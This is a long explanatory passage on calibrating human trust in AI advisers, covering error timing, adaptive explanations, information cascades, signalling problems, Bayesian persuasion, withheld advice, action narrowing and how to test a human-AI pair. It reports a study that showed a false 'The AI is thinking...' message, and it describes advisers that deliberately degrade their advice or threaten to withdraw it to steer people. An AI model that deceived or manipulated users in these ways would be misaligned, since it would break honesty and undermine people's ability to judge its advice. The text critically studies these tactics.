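The trust ratings helped identify when errors were likely. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

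### How errors change trust

Trust changes as people see a system succeed and fail, but it doesn't depend only on the number of failures. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with an AI's classifications. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. For most of them, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. For the others, it made no errors. The false alarm was either minor or severe, according to ratings from a separate group.

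After the last image, participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

In the military scenario, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe error at the end than after no error. In the social media scenario, the difference was 0.55 points and wasn't statistically significant. These results don't show that late errors matter only in military work, because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people and the scenario had no significant effect overall.

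A severe error is a good reason to be more cautious, but its position in the sequence isn't, because the AI was right about 13 of the 14 images wherever the error came. Participants gave only one rating, immediately after the last image, so we can't tell how long the effect of a late error lasts. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the effect by arranging a system's outputs to end on a success. The workshop should therefore be equally wary of ratings collected after a sales demonstration and ratings collected just after a memorable failure.

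Lost trust may also be slow to return. When the recommendations in Love and colleagues' experiment became accurate again, the average weight participants gave them recovered only to 0.46, compared with 0.57 at the start. Participants' first estimates had improved with practice, which could justify a slightly lower weight, but their revised estimates were less accurate than before.

Love and colleagues suggest a reason. Someone who believes that the advice is always close to the truth has to give up this belief after one very bad recommendation, while one good recommendation does little to change the mind of someone who believes that the advice is erratic, because erratic advice is sometimes right.

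### Judging the advice before deciding

Trust can also change without any new evidence about the system. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) had 192 people, including 43 student military officers, look at 21 images annotated by a simulated AI. One group said whether they agreed with the AI's advice on each image, while the other only acknowledged it. Both groups then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI. The time for this rating varied from 5 to 35 seconds.

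The group that had judged the advice gave consistently higher ratings. These ratings weren't better calibrated, because the AI was right only 48% of the time, which the participants didn't know.

Humr and Canan treated a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate and tested the results against the law of total probability:

$$P(\text{delegate}) = P(\text{agree})\,P(\text{delegate}\mid\text{agree}) + P(\text{disagree})\,P(\text{delegate}\mid\text{disagree}) .$$

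Suppose that 60% of the people who judge the advice agree with it, and that 70% of those who agree delegate, compared with 30% of those who disagree. In total, 54% delegate (0.42 + 0.12). If people in the other group have the same opinions but don't state them, 54% of them should delegate too. In the experiment, the share of people who delegated differed between the two groups at most of the time settings.

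Humr and Canan explain the difference with quantum probability, which borrows its mathematics from physics. An ordinary probability model assumes that each person already either agrees or disagrees, and that a question only reveals which. In the quantum model, a person has no settled opinion until someone asks. Until then, both possible opinions affect her decision, and their effects can strengthen or cancel each other like overlapping waves. This adds an interference term to the sum:

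$$P(\text{delegate}) = 0.42 + 0.12 + 2\sqrt{0.42\times0.12}\,\cos\theta .$$

If only 44% of people delegate when they haven't judged the advice, the model fits with $\cos\theta = -0.22$. But other values of $\theta$ would fit any share from 9% to 99%, so explaining one such difference is weak evidence for the model. Humr and Canan also describe a more complicated version that changes over time and can represent someone who wavers before deciding.

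The results may have simpler explanations. People who have just said they agree with the AI may want to be consistent. They may also have looked at the image more carefully than people who only had to acknowledge the advice. An ordinary model can fit the results if it lets the question change how likely people are to delegate, although Humr and Canan point out that their data then can't test the model. The size of the difference also depends on the cut-off of 75. In addition, a statement about future delegation is neither trust itself nor observed reliance.

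In *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, Van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to trust over a longer period. In their experiment, 34 people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated and saw an AI's answer after each judgment. The experimenters made the AI agree with the participant's answer about 75% of the time. After every 28 faces, participants rated the AI's reliability.

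In their model, each agreement pushes a person's unsettled state towards higher ratings, each disagreement pushes it towards lower ones, and giving a rating settles it temporarily. The model fit the ratings reasonably well, but it has four adjustable parameters for each person and only 20 ratings to fit. A running score that rises after agreement and falls after disagreement might fit as well without quantum mathematics. Van der Meer and colleagues call it debatable whether a rating settles the person's state at all.

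A designer can learn from Humr and Canan's experiment without choosing between these models. Asking the inspector whether she agrees with each label may make her more willing to hand over decisions, so the workshop should check whether this step improves her final answers before adding it.

### Confidence, explanations and pauses

A common way to calibrate trust is to show how confident the system is in each case. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the aid gave its answer with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the third, participants saw only the colour. The aid raised participants' $d'$ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with the number, and by 0.55 in the one without it. Even perfect use of the number would have added only about 0.3, and participants knew little about it except that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct.

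Other displays have also had limited benefits. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, cite an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence improved trust calibration but not performance. This can happen if the person does no better than the AI in the cases where the AI is unsure, because knowing when to doubt its advice doesn't give her a better answer.

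Srinivasan and Thomason tested support that depends on the person's current level of trust. The procedure has four steps:

1. After each case, tell the person the right answer and ask her to rate her trust in the AI from 0 to 10.
2. If the rating is below 5, add three or four sentences that support the AI's next answer, and make her wait 15 seconds before she can give her final answer.
3. If the rating is above 8, add one or two reasons why the AI's next answer may be wrong.
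4. Otherwise, show only the AI's answer and its confidence.

When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed and trust was very low or very high, so the gains over a whole session were smaller.

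The procedure also worked with a real language model, the small LLaMA-3.1-8B. Accuracy in the same kind of case was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them.

Always giving everyone the same explanations worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate. Among laypeople using a well-calibrated AI, always showing explanations increased under-reliance when trust was low, perhaps because they had seen too many plausible explanations for wrong answers.

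When people's trust was high, a forced 10-second pause after the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason instead showed the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer, which made little difference. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning, and users who found this out would have good reason to trust the system less.

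Adaptive support is hard to transfer to most workplaces because people seldom learn the right answer immediately, and few would want to rate their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of previous cases, but their estimates correlated with the actual ratings at about 0.5 at most and were poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust.

The comparison is also weakened because it looks only at moments of low or high trust, which means it is no longer fully randomised. Once the support has changed people's experience of the AI, the groups with and without support reach those levels of trust at different moments and for different reasons.

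High trust may also be deserved. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, giving the person reasons for doubt can do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare trust with the AI's actual ability. The workshop could avoid trust ratings by comparing the inspector's switch rate with the ideal one. The inspector in the table adopts the label in 31% of disagreements but should adopt it in about 53%. She needs encouragement to follow the system more often, even if she says she trusts it completely.

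### A second algorithm that recommends whom to trust

Henrique and Santos leave the decision about trust to another algorithm, a contextual bandit, which learns from the results of its own choices what works best in which circumstances. For each case, it does the following:

1. It takes in the facts of the case, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the team's provisional decision.
2. It estimates the best answer.
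3. It marks each opinion that matches this estimate as one to trust, and the others as ones to distrust.
4. It observes the reward and updates its estimates.

They measure calibration by the total reward that the team loses through its choices:

$$T = \left|\sum_t R_t^* - \sum_t r_t\right| ,$$

where $R_t^*$ is the reward for the best possible decision in case $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward the team actually received. If each right answer in the workshop is worth one point, the inspector in the table has a $T$ of 23. An ideal inspector would still have a $T$ of about 22, because both signals are noisy. Nearly all of this "miscalibration" is therefore error that no change in trust could prevent.

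On data from three earlier studies, following the algorithm's estimates would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the participants received. This calculation leaves out the user's decision about whether to believe the algorithm. In practice, the algorithm would be the inspector's third adviser, and the inspector would have to learn how far to trust it too. If its estimates were really that much better than the team's decisions, the workshop should consider letting the algorithm decide. Henrique and Santos leave tests with live users to future research.

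### When an update undoes calibration

An update can leave the inspector's trust miscalibrated even if it improves the system. Suppose the workshop moves the system's threshold from −0.35 to 0.16, the best setting for the inspector and system together, but doesn't tell her. If she keeps her old thresholds, the expected cost rises from 0.221 to 0.222 instead of falling to 0.217.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) drew attention to this problem in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with an example from medicine. A doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she follows its wrong predictions because she still trusts it for them.

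They tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from the AI and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the answer themselves, with no gain or loss. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors depended on visible features that players could learn, such as an object being both blue and square.

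After 75 of the 150 objects, an update made the AI 85% accurate. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on new kinds of object, they did worse than players whose AI hadn't changed.

The payoffs explain why. A player who knows exactly when the AI is wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object with the old version and 3.4 cents with the new one. The update therefore earns her at most 0.2 cents more per object, and accepting one unexpected error cancels the gain from 80 objects.

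Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In one test on predicting deaths in hospital, compatibility was only 40%, although the new version was better overall. The test probably exaggerates the usual problem, because the old version had learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000.

Their remedy is to change what the new version minimises during training:

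$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D .$$

$L$ is the usual penalty for errors, $D$ is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of the extra penalty. Up to a point, increasing $\lambda_c$ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. A workshop that buys its system can't retrain it this way, but it can run both versions on the same parts and show the inspector where the new one makes errors that the old one didn't.

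### Whether trust is the right target

All these methods assume that the advice is either right or wrong and that the person has to work out which. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions aren't like this. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to trust the AI about which path was shorter, but shelter turned out to matter more.

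Instead of relying on the AI, he could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker. Benk and Sokol call the choice between such strategies for dealing with uncertainty a second-order decision, meaning a decision about how to decide. Trust calibration addresses only whether one of these strategies, delegating to the AI, is warranted.

Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for "small-world" problems, in which people know the options and the possible outcomes. Calibration requires a right answer to compare the advice with, a fixed set of options, and goals that don't change while the person is using the AI. In "large-world" problems, people may lack all three. For these, Benk and Sokol would rather have the person and the AI work out the goals, the options and a suitable strategy together.

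Defenders of calibration can reply that large problems contain small ones. The hiker still needs to know which path is shorter, and trusting a wrong answer could harm him. They can also appeal to decision theory. Guo and colleagues (2024) propose judging reliance against the best result a rational person could achieve with known payoffs. To apply this to the hiker, a designer would have to put a value on shelter and on waiting, and might then notice that a system that recommends the shortest path answers the wrong question. Benk and Sokol respond that the hard part of the decision is already over by the time someone can specify all the payoffs.

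Their response has merit for a decision that someone makes once, with unclear goals. But their alternative, judging a decision by the process behind it, is difficult to test, and they admit that few people would call the hiker's choice a success after his injury. The workshop's problem is much closer to a small world, since every part is either faulty or sound and dismantling it shows which. Even there, the inspector may be able to set a doubtful part aside and have it dismantled before anyone decides, an option that no measure of reliance includes.

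## Structuring influence on later decisions

A decision can influence later ones in three ways: it can teach later deciders something, change the situation they face, and change their habits and skill. So far, the workshop's inspector has judged each part separately, and only the system's output could influence her. In a larger workshop, several people might check the same part in turn, or a robot might adjust the part before anyone inspects it. An inspector who has used the system for a year may also have forgotten how to work without it.

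### How a wrong answer spreads

Economists call it an information cascade when it makes sense for people to follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence shows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), mentions patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

In their basic example, people decide one after another. To adapt it to the workshop, suppose that half the parts are faulty and that each inspector has a test that shows "faulty" or "sound" and is right 70% of the time. Each inspector sees the earlier inspectors' answers but not their test results.

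1. Ann goes first and gives the answer that her test shows.
2. Bob can infer Ann's result from her answer. If his own test shows the same, he agrees with her. If it shows the opposite, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ann and Bob disagree, Carol follows her own test. If they agree, she gives the same answer as they did, even if her test shows the opposite. Ann's result cancels hers, and Bob's probably matches Ann's.

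If Ann and Bob agree, Carol's answer reveals nothing about her test. The next inspector is then in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that. Ann and Bob agree on 79% of parts, and about a quarter of the answers they agree on are wrong. For a test with accuracy $p$, the chance that a long line of inspectors settles on the right answer is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)} .$$

When the test is 70% accurate, a hundred inspectors in a line reach 75% accuracy, only 5 percentage points more than one inspector working alone.

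A slightly better first decider makes the line worse. If Ann's test is right 71% of the time, Bob and everyone after him should always follow her, so the whole line is right 71% of the time. An AI that is slightly more accurate than each inspector would have the same effect if it answered first. The survey mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which limited the senior judges' influence. Cascades can still form quickly in that order.

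A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on very little evidence. One more test result of the same quality, if everyone can see it, can be enough to make the next inspector use her own test again.

### Why a dissent should count most

This cascade can form because the tests are bounded, meaning their evidence can only be so strong. No single result can outweigh two earlier answers. The readings in the original workshop are unbounded, because normally distributed noise occasionally produces an extremely high or low value. A high enough reading should still persuade the next inspector to say "faulty", however many people have said "sound". Herding therefore does not occur in the chains that Seo and colleagues study.

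When evidence is unbounded, a long enough line of people eventually settles on the right answer. Kavaler (2019), in *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning*, credits this result to Smith and Sørensen. But settling can take a very long time. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, show that when evidence is normally distributed, people learn significantly more slowly from each other's decisions than from each other's evidence.

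Suppose the original workshop, where 70% of parts are faulty, adds a third decider who sees both the system's label and the inspector's answer. If everyone knows the base rate and the error rates, the third decider should draw these conclusions:

| System's label | Inspector's answer after seeing it | Chance of a fault | Third decider's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | 81% | −0.94 |
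| Sound | Faulty | 65% | −0.13 |
| Faulty | Sound | 38% | 0.99 |
| Sound | Sound | 26% | 1.55 |

In the two middle rows, the same two answers support opposite conclusions depending on their order. The inspector's answer counts for more because she has already taken the label into account and contradicts the label only if her own evidence is strong enough.

A dissent after a long run of agreement is even more informative. Seo and colleagues give the example of four answers of 0 followed by a 1. In the workshop, four answers of "sound" in a row reduce the chance of a fault to 18%. If the fifth decider then says "faulty", the chance rises to 61%, because at that point the fifth decider would dissent on only 2% of sound parts, compared with 15% of faulty ones.

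All this assumes that the fifth decider saw the earlier answers. If all five had answered independently, using the threshold for working alone, one "faulty" and four "sound" would mean only a 1% chance of a fault. The workshop's records should therefore show what each person had seen before answering. A dissent is also weaker evidence if the person gives other people's answers too little weight, as many participants in the experiments on advice did.

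### Recording answers before sharing them

The workshop can prevent cascades by having each inspector record an answer before seeing anyone else's. With the 70% accurate tests, a simple majority of these independent answers does much better than the last person in a line:

| Number of inspectors | Accuracy of the last in a line | Accuracy of a majority of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 78% |
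| 5 | 75% | 84% |
| 9 | 75% | 90% |

Three independent answers are better than an endless line, and the workshop does no more tests per inspector.

If the inspectors have to work in a line, the workshop can ask any inspector who would otherwise toss a coin to follow her own test. This doesn't make her less accurate, since both answers are equally likely to be right, and it lets the next inspector infer her result. If everyone does this, the eventual accuracy of the line rises from 75% to 84%. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly point out that an overconfident person, who trusts her own test slightly too much, can help everyone after her.

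Another solution is to let people revise their answers. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) shows that a large group can learn the truth, even when the strength of each member's evidence is bounded, if its members observe each other repeatedly so that information flows in both directions.

Independent answers help much less when there are few deciders and their evidence is unbounded. In the original workshop, the expected cost with three deciders is 0.1984 if the second sees the first's answer and 0.1976 if the first two answer independently, a difference of only 0.0008. With so few deciders, the better reason to have people record their answers before seeing advice is that they may follow bad advice.

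### When an action is also a message

These deciders all leave the part as they found it. If an earlier decider changes something physical, later ones have to deal with the result, and they may also learn something from it. Engineers who study such problems begin with the information structure, the specification of who knows what at the moment of each decision. Yüksel (2018), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, gives the standard classification:

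- In a **classical** structure, each decider knows everything that all the earlier ones knew.
- In a **partially nested** structure, this is required only where it matters: if an earlier decider's action affects what a later one observes, the later one also knows what the earlier one knew.
- Any other structure is **nonclassical**.

The structure is classical if the workshop's system passes on its full reading and nonclassical if it passes on only a label, because the label affects what the inspector knows without telling her the reading. This is why the system's best threshold depended on how she would use the label, and why a designer had to calculate both thresholds together.

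In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a famous example of how hard nonclassical problems can be. Suppose a robot and then a technician adjust a shaft that is off-centre by a distance $x$. The robot measures $x$ exactly, but its adjustment $u_0$ causes costly wear. The technician can make any correction $u_1$ for free but has only a noisy gauge, which shows $x+u_0+w$, where $w$ is the noise. In the notation of Gattami (2017), in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive*, they want to minimise

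$$E\left[k_0u_0^2 + (x+u_0-u_1)^2\right] ,$$

where $k_0$ is the price of wear and the second term is the remaining error. Let $k_0 = 0.04$, and let $x$ and $w$ be normally distributed with standard deviations of 5 and 1.

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The robot centres the shaft | 1.00 |
| The robot does nothing and the technician uses the gauge | 0.96 |
| The robot corrects the best fixed fraction of the error | 0.96 |
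| The robot moves the shaft to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 0.40 |
| The technician also knows the robot's measurement | 0 |

In the fourth strategy, the robot doesn't try to centre the shaft and often moves it further away. But the technician then has to distinguish only two positions, which is easy with this gauge, and can correct the error almost perfectly. The robot's action works as a message, so both of them have to know the code. The last row needs no code, because the technician can correct the error exactly without the robot doing anything.

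Some strategies are better than the one in the fourth row, but nobody has found a formula for the best one, as Zhu and Başar (2026) note in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. They study longer chains, where each decider in the middle has to interpret the previous one's message and pass on a new one with the same action. Even when they limited every decider except the last to proportional adjustments, they found three different solutions for a chain of three, each better than any small variation of it. As they increased the initial uncertainty, the best solution changed abruptly at two points. A designer who improves such a chain through small changes can therefore get stuck on the wrong solution. It is usually much easier to send the technician the robot's measurement.

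### Advisers with their own goals

The robot and the technician want the same result, but an adviser may want a different one. The workshop's system might come from a company that sells replacement parts and earns more when the inspector scraps a part. Economists study this situation as Bayesian persuasion. The adviser announces in advance what it will reveal in each circumstance, and the inspector knows this rule and draws the right conclusions from what she hears. The adviser can't deceive her about the rule but can choose one that serves its own interests.

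*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a series of decisions in which each action changes the situation for the next. One example is a navigation app whose users want short journeys, while its owner wants to sell them a better service.

In their worked example, a person can place a bet to win or lose one point, and only the adviser knows which choice will win. After the bet, she can return to bet again or move on to where the adviser wants her to go. Without advice she doesn't bet, and the adviser earns nothing. If she thinks only about her next reward, the adviser can simply tell her the truth. She bets, then moves on, and the adviser earns 6. But if she thinks ahead, honest advice makes the bet so attractive that she keeps returning to it, and the adviser earns only 1.33.

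The adviser can do better by giving less accurate advice. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and a random one otherwise, its advice is right 55% of the time, which is enough to make her bet but not enough to bring her back. It can do better still by always telling the truth but threatening to stop advising her if she doesn't move on when it tells her to. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compares this to a grim trigger, a strategy in repeated games that punishes a single deviation forever.

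Gan and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the best rule for people who consider only the next reward. For people who think ahead, even finding a rule guaranteed to come close to the best is NP-hard, but an efficient method can find a good rule that uses threats. This should concern anyone who depends on a single adviser, because it makes manipulation easier to plan.

If the two parties' goals match, the adviser should reveal everything. A company with other interests may make its system's advice deliberately vague, and the workshop can't distinguish this from the output of a noisy sensor using the labels alone. When it buys a system from such a company, it should therefore ask for the raw sensor readings as well as the labels.

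### Withholding advice to keep people listening

An adviser that shares the person's goals may also have a reason to stay silent. The rules for silence discussed earlier withhold advice that wouldn't help with the current case. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, consider the effect on later cases too. Their example is a driver who gets collision warnings every time she parks in her own garage and learns to ignore them.

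In their model, engagement, $\theta$, is the probability that the person follows the next piece of advice. If she would have been right anyway, advice lowers her engagement to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta .$$

If the advice saves her from an error, or if she makes an error without it, her engagement rises to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,(1-\theta) .$$

With the default $\eta = 0.3$, five unnecessary warnings reduce a driver's engagement from 1 to 0.17. One useful warning that she follows then raises it to 0.42.

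The system can't observe engagement directly, so it estimates engagement from whether her decisions are right. It then simulates what would happen over the next few steps if it advised her or stayed silent, and chooses the option with the better expected result.

Steyvers and Mayer simulated people who were always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, with advice that was always correct. In one run of 100 decisions, people were right 91% of the time with planned advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In a broader comparison with the same settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so planned advice beat constant advice by only 3 percentage points.

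This advantage depends on people rarely making errors in familiar situations. If they are right in only 80% of these, the best plan is to advise them every time. If they are right in 90%, planning still adds about 2 points, but the system advises people only about half the time, so they make some errors that it could have prevented. A hospital might find this hard to defend to a patient affected by such an error.

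Steyvers and Mayer haven't yet tested the model on people. The finance experiment described earlier supports the model only for participants who considered themselves skilled, so a system that assumes everyone gets tired of advice could withhold it from people who would have used it.

### Precise advice and lasting skill

Someone who readily follows advice may still learn little from it. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri compare precise advice, which tells a person what to do, with broad advice, which explains how to decide. In the workshop, "scrap this part" would be precise, and "a rattle matters less if the mounting is loose" would be broad.

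In their model, the probability that a person takes the best action while she has advice is

$$\pi = \alpha + \beta e ,$$

where $e$ is her effort, $\alpha$ is how easily she can follow the advice without effort, and $\beta$ is how much her effort helps. Precise advice has a higher $\alpha$ and broad advice a higher $\beta$, so people put more effort into broad advice. Afterwards, they face a new task without advice. What they learned through effort transfers better to a different task than an action they simply copied.

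With the values from one of their examples, a person takes the best action on the first task 50.5% of the time with precise advice and 48.0% with broad advice. If the second task is halfway between identical and completely different, she then takes the best action 34% of the time after precise advice and 37% after broad advice. If the two tasks are almost the same, precise advice is better for both, because she can repeat what she did before. If they have nothing in common, neither kind of advice helps with the second.

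Blaettchen and Sinchaisri tested these predictions in two online experiments in which people drove a simulated electric car along a motorway. At each exit, participants decided whether to stop and how much to charge. Every stop cost 30 minutes plus charging time, charging slowed as the battery filled, and running out of power cost 300 minutes. The best strategy was to charge enough for the next one or two stretches of road, allowing for the worst possible traffic. Precise advice was a number, while broad advice was a guideline that participants had to turn into a number themselves.

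Precise advice improved results most while it was available, but broad advice could lead to more robust results after the advice ended, particularly when conditions had changed substantially but not completely.

They also argue that broad advice has a greater learning advantage in longer tasks. Someone who always follows the best advice sees only the situations that good decisions lead to, while someone who makes errors also sees how to recover from them. Their proof partly assumes this conclusion, because it takes as given that a person who follows the best advice exactly never reaches a situation they can learn from. Still, an inspector who always follows the label would get little practice in judging parts alone. The workshop could give her broad advice during training and precise advice when many parts are waiting, and have her judge some parts unaided to check that she still can. What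 she learns under one arrangement may carry over to the next, which complicates any trial that compares the two.

### Letting the AI narrow the choices

An AI can also influence a series of decisions by removing the options it rates worst and letting people choose among the rest, so they don't need to know when to trust it. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game about fighting a forest fire in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*.

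The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chooses one burning tile to extinguish, while the other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. A burning tile that the player leaves alone burns out after three steps. The game ends when no fires remain, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. Each choice therefore determines which fires the player faces next.

The AI, a neural network trained on the game, rates every burning tile at each step. The system turns these ratings into a list of options as follows:

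1. It rescales the ratings so that the best option has a rating of 1 and the worst has 0.
2. It adds a small random bonus, $W$, to every rating except the best.
3. It keeps the best option and every other option $a$ for which

$$\tilde q(a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon ,$$

where $\tilde q(a)$ is the rescaled rating. The game shows the remaining tiles as faded, and the player can't select them.

The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how much freedom the player has. At 1 she can choose any burning tile, and at 0 she can almost always choose only the tile the AI rates highest. Suppose four tiles have ratings of 1, 0.93, 0.88 and 0, and the bonus is 0.01. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, she can choose between the first two. If it is 0.15, she can also choose the third.

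To find the best value of $\varepsilon$, Straitouri and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, in which each choice is a value of $\varepsilon$ and its result is the score from a whole game. The random bonus ensures that a small change in $\varepsilon$ changes the average result only slightly, so one value also provides information about its neighbours. The algorithm uses this in four steps:

1. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and has people play several games at the midpoint of each.
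2. It discards any interval whose average result is too far below the best to be likely to contain the best value.
3. It splits the remaining intervals in half and tests the new midpoints with more games.
4. It repeats this until it has used up its budget of games, then returns the midpoint with the best average.

In the experiment, 1,600 people each played 10 games, with $\varepsilon$ set to many different values. Players did best when it was around 0.1, with an average reward 29.65% higher than that of people playing without help and 2.31% higher than that of the AI playing alone. The reward counts each tile that catches fire as a loss, so they lost about 30% fewer tiles than people without help and 2% fewer than the AI. The AI alone would have cut the losses by about 28%, so most of the improvement came from the AI, but people's choices still contributed.

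The search algorithm also found the best value, and needed fewer games than a method that tests all values equally. But Straitouri and colleagues ran it on the recorded games rather than with live players. The run they show in detail uses a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people played. They also assumed that results change much more gradually with $\varepsilon$ than their proof guarantees. A hospital or workshop would probably have to test a few values instead.

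With the best $\varepsilon$, the pair should do at least as well on average as the person or the AI alone, because $\varepsilon$ can be set to give the person full freedom or almost none. This is a strong argument for the design, but only for average performance. The same $\varepsilon$ applies to every player and situation, so it may hold back an expert while leaving a beginner with too many options. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that varying $\varepsilon$ by situation might improve results.

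The person also loses the power to overrule the AI. This matters little in the game, where the AI and the player see the same map. In the workshop, only the inspector can read a customer's note about a dropped part. If the system has removed "scrap" from her options, she can't act on the note. She may also have to answer for a decision she wouldn't have made freely. Her skill could suffer too, for the same reason as with precise advice, but the experiment didn't measure this.

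One possible compromise is to let her restore the missing options if she gives a reason. The workshop would then have to test the design again, since people might restore options mainly when they are wrong. Straitouri and colleagues also warn that their method maximises only the average reward, and that high-stakes uses would have to consider safety and fairness. For an irreversible decision, the person may need to be able to refuse every option on the list, even if this lowers the average result.

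### Learning from delayed results

In a long series of decisions, people may also learn the wrong lesson, because they see the result only at the end and can't tell which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game, analysing the play of 26 people over six games each. Players had five aircraft and decided every minute, for up to seven minutes, how many to send out. One AI adviser recommended how many should defend the player's aircraft carrier, and another how many should attack the enemy's.

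The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players tended to score higher when they sent defenders out late and gradually, but the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, which made less difference.

After a bad game, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack. They did this much less often after a good game ($p = 0.002$). Players who responded this way to a bad game corrected the less important decision and continued to follow the more harmful advice. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on having too few defenders, so they held aircraft back from the attack without reconsidering when to send the defenders.

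Players also became more cautious after losing by at least 4 points than after winning by at least 4 ($p = 0.043$). The difference wasn't significant with a cut-off of 1 point.

The study is small, and its statistical tests count each change of strategy separately, although the same people contributed several. Parakh and Feigh also infer whom players blamed from changes in the players' strategy. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to the next game, which usually had a different level of difficulty.

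Even so, the workshop could easily create the same problem. If the inspector hears only at the end of the month that too many repaired machines have failed, she may start to distrust the system when her own handling of "sound" labels was at fault, or doubt herself when the system was at fault. The workshop can help her by tracing each failed machine back to the part, its label and the answers she gave before and after seeing the label.

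## Testing the arrangement

Tracing a failed machine back to its label helps the inspector learn from one case, but it doesn't show whether she and the system work well together. To find out, the workshop has to compare the pair with each working alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a human-AI workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In all six clinical settings whose data they reanalysed, clinicians did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, so none met this standard. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the human and AI together did better than either alone.

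Amin and colleagues use "augmentation" to mean that the AI improves the person's decisions, and "complementarity" to mean that the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A study that reports only augmentation leaves open whether the AI would do better alone, and therefore whether the person should be involved.

### Three results for the same parts

The workshop needs a batch of parts with the usual mix of sound and faulty ones. The test has four steps:

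1. The system labels every part, and the workshop stores the labels.
2. The inspector judges every part without seeing its label.
3. Some weeks later, she judges the same parts in a new order, this time with the labels, exactly as she would at work.
4. The workshop dismantles the parts to find out which were faulty.

A second inspector can do steps 2 and 3 in the opposite order, to show how much of any difference comes from practice. Having each inspector answer, see the label and answer again would be quicker, but it would test only an arrangement in which people answer first.

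Suppose the workshop tests 1,000 parts and gets the results below. The first three rows are made up, and the last is the ideal calculated earlier, rounded.

| Who decides | Sound parts scrapped, of 300 | Faulty parts missed, of 700 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 194 | 61 | 255 |
| System alone | 191 | 62 | 253 |
| Inspector with the label | 172 | 59 | 231 |
| Calculated ideal | 161 | 61 | 221 |

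The inspector overruled the AI's label on 192 parts, correctly on 107 and wrongly on 85, so the pair made 22 fewer errors than the AI alone. A pair can beat its AI only if the person's correct overrulings outnumber the wrong ones, however accurate the person is alone.

A difference of 22 could still be luck. Khosravi and Huo keep the pair only if a lower confidence bound on its advantage is above zero in both comparisons:

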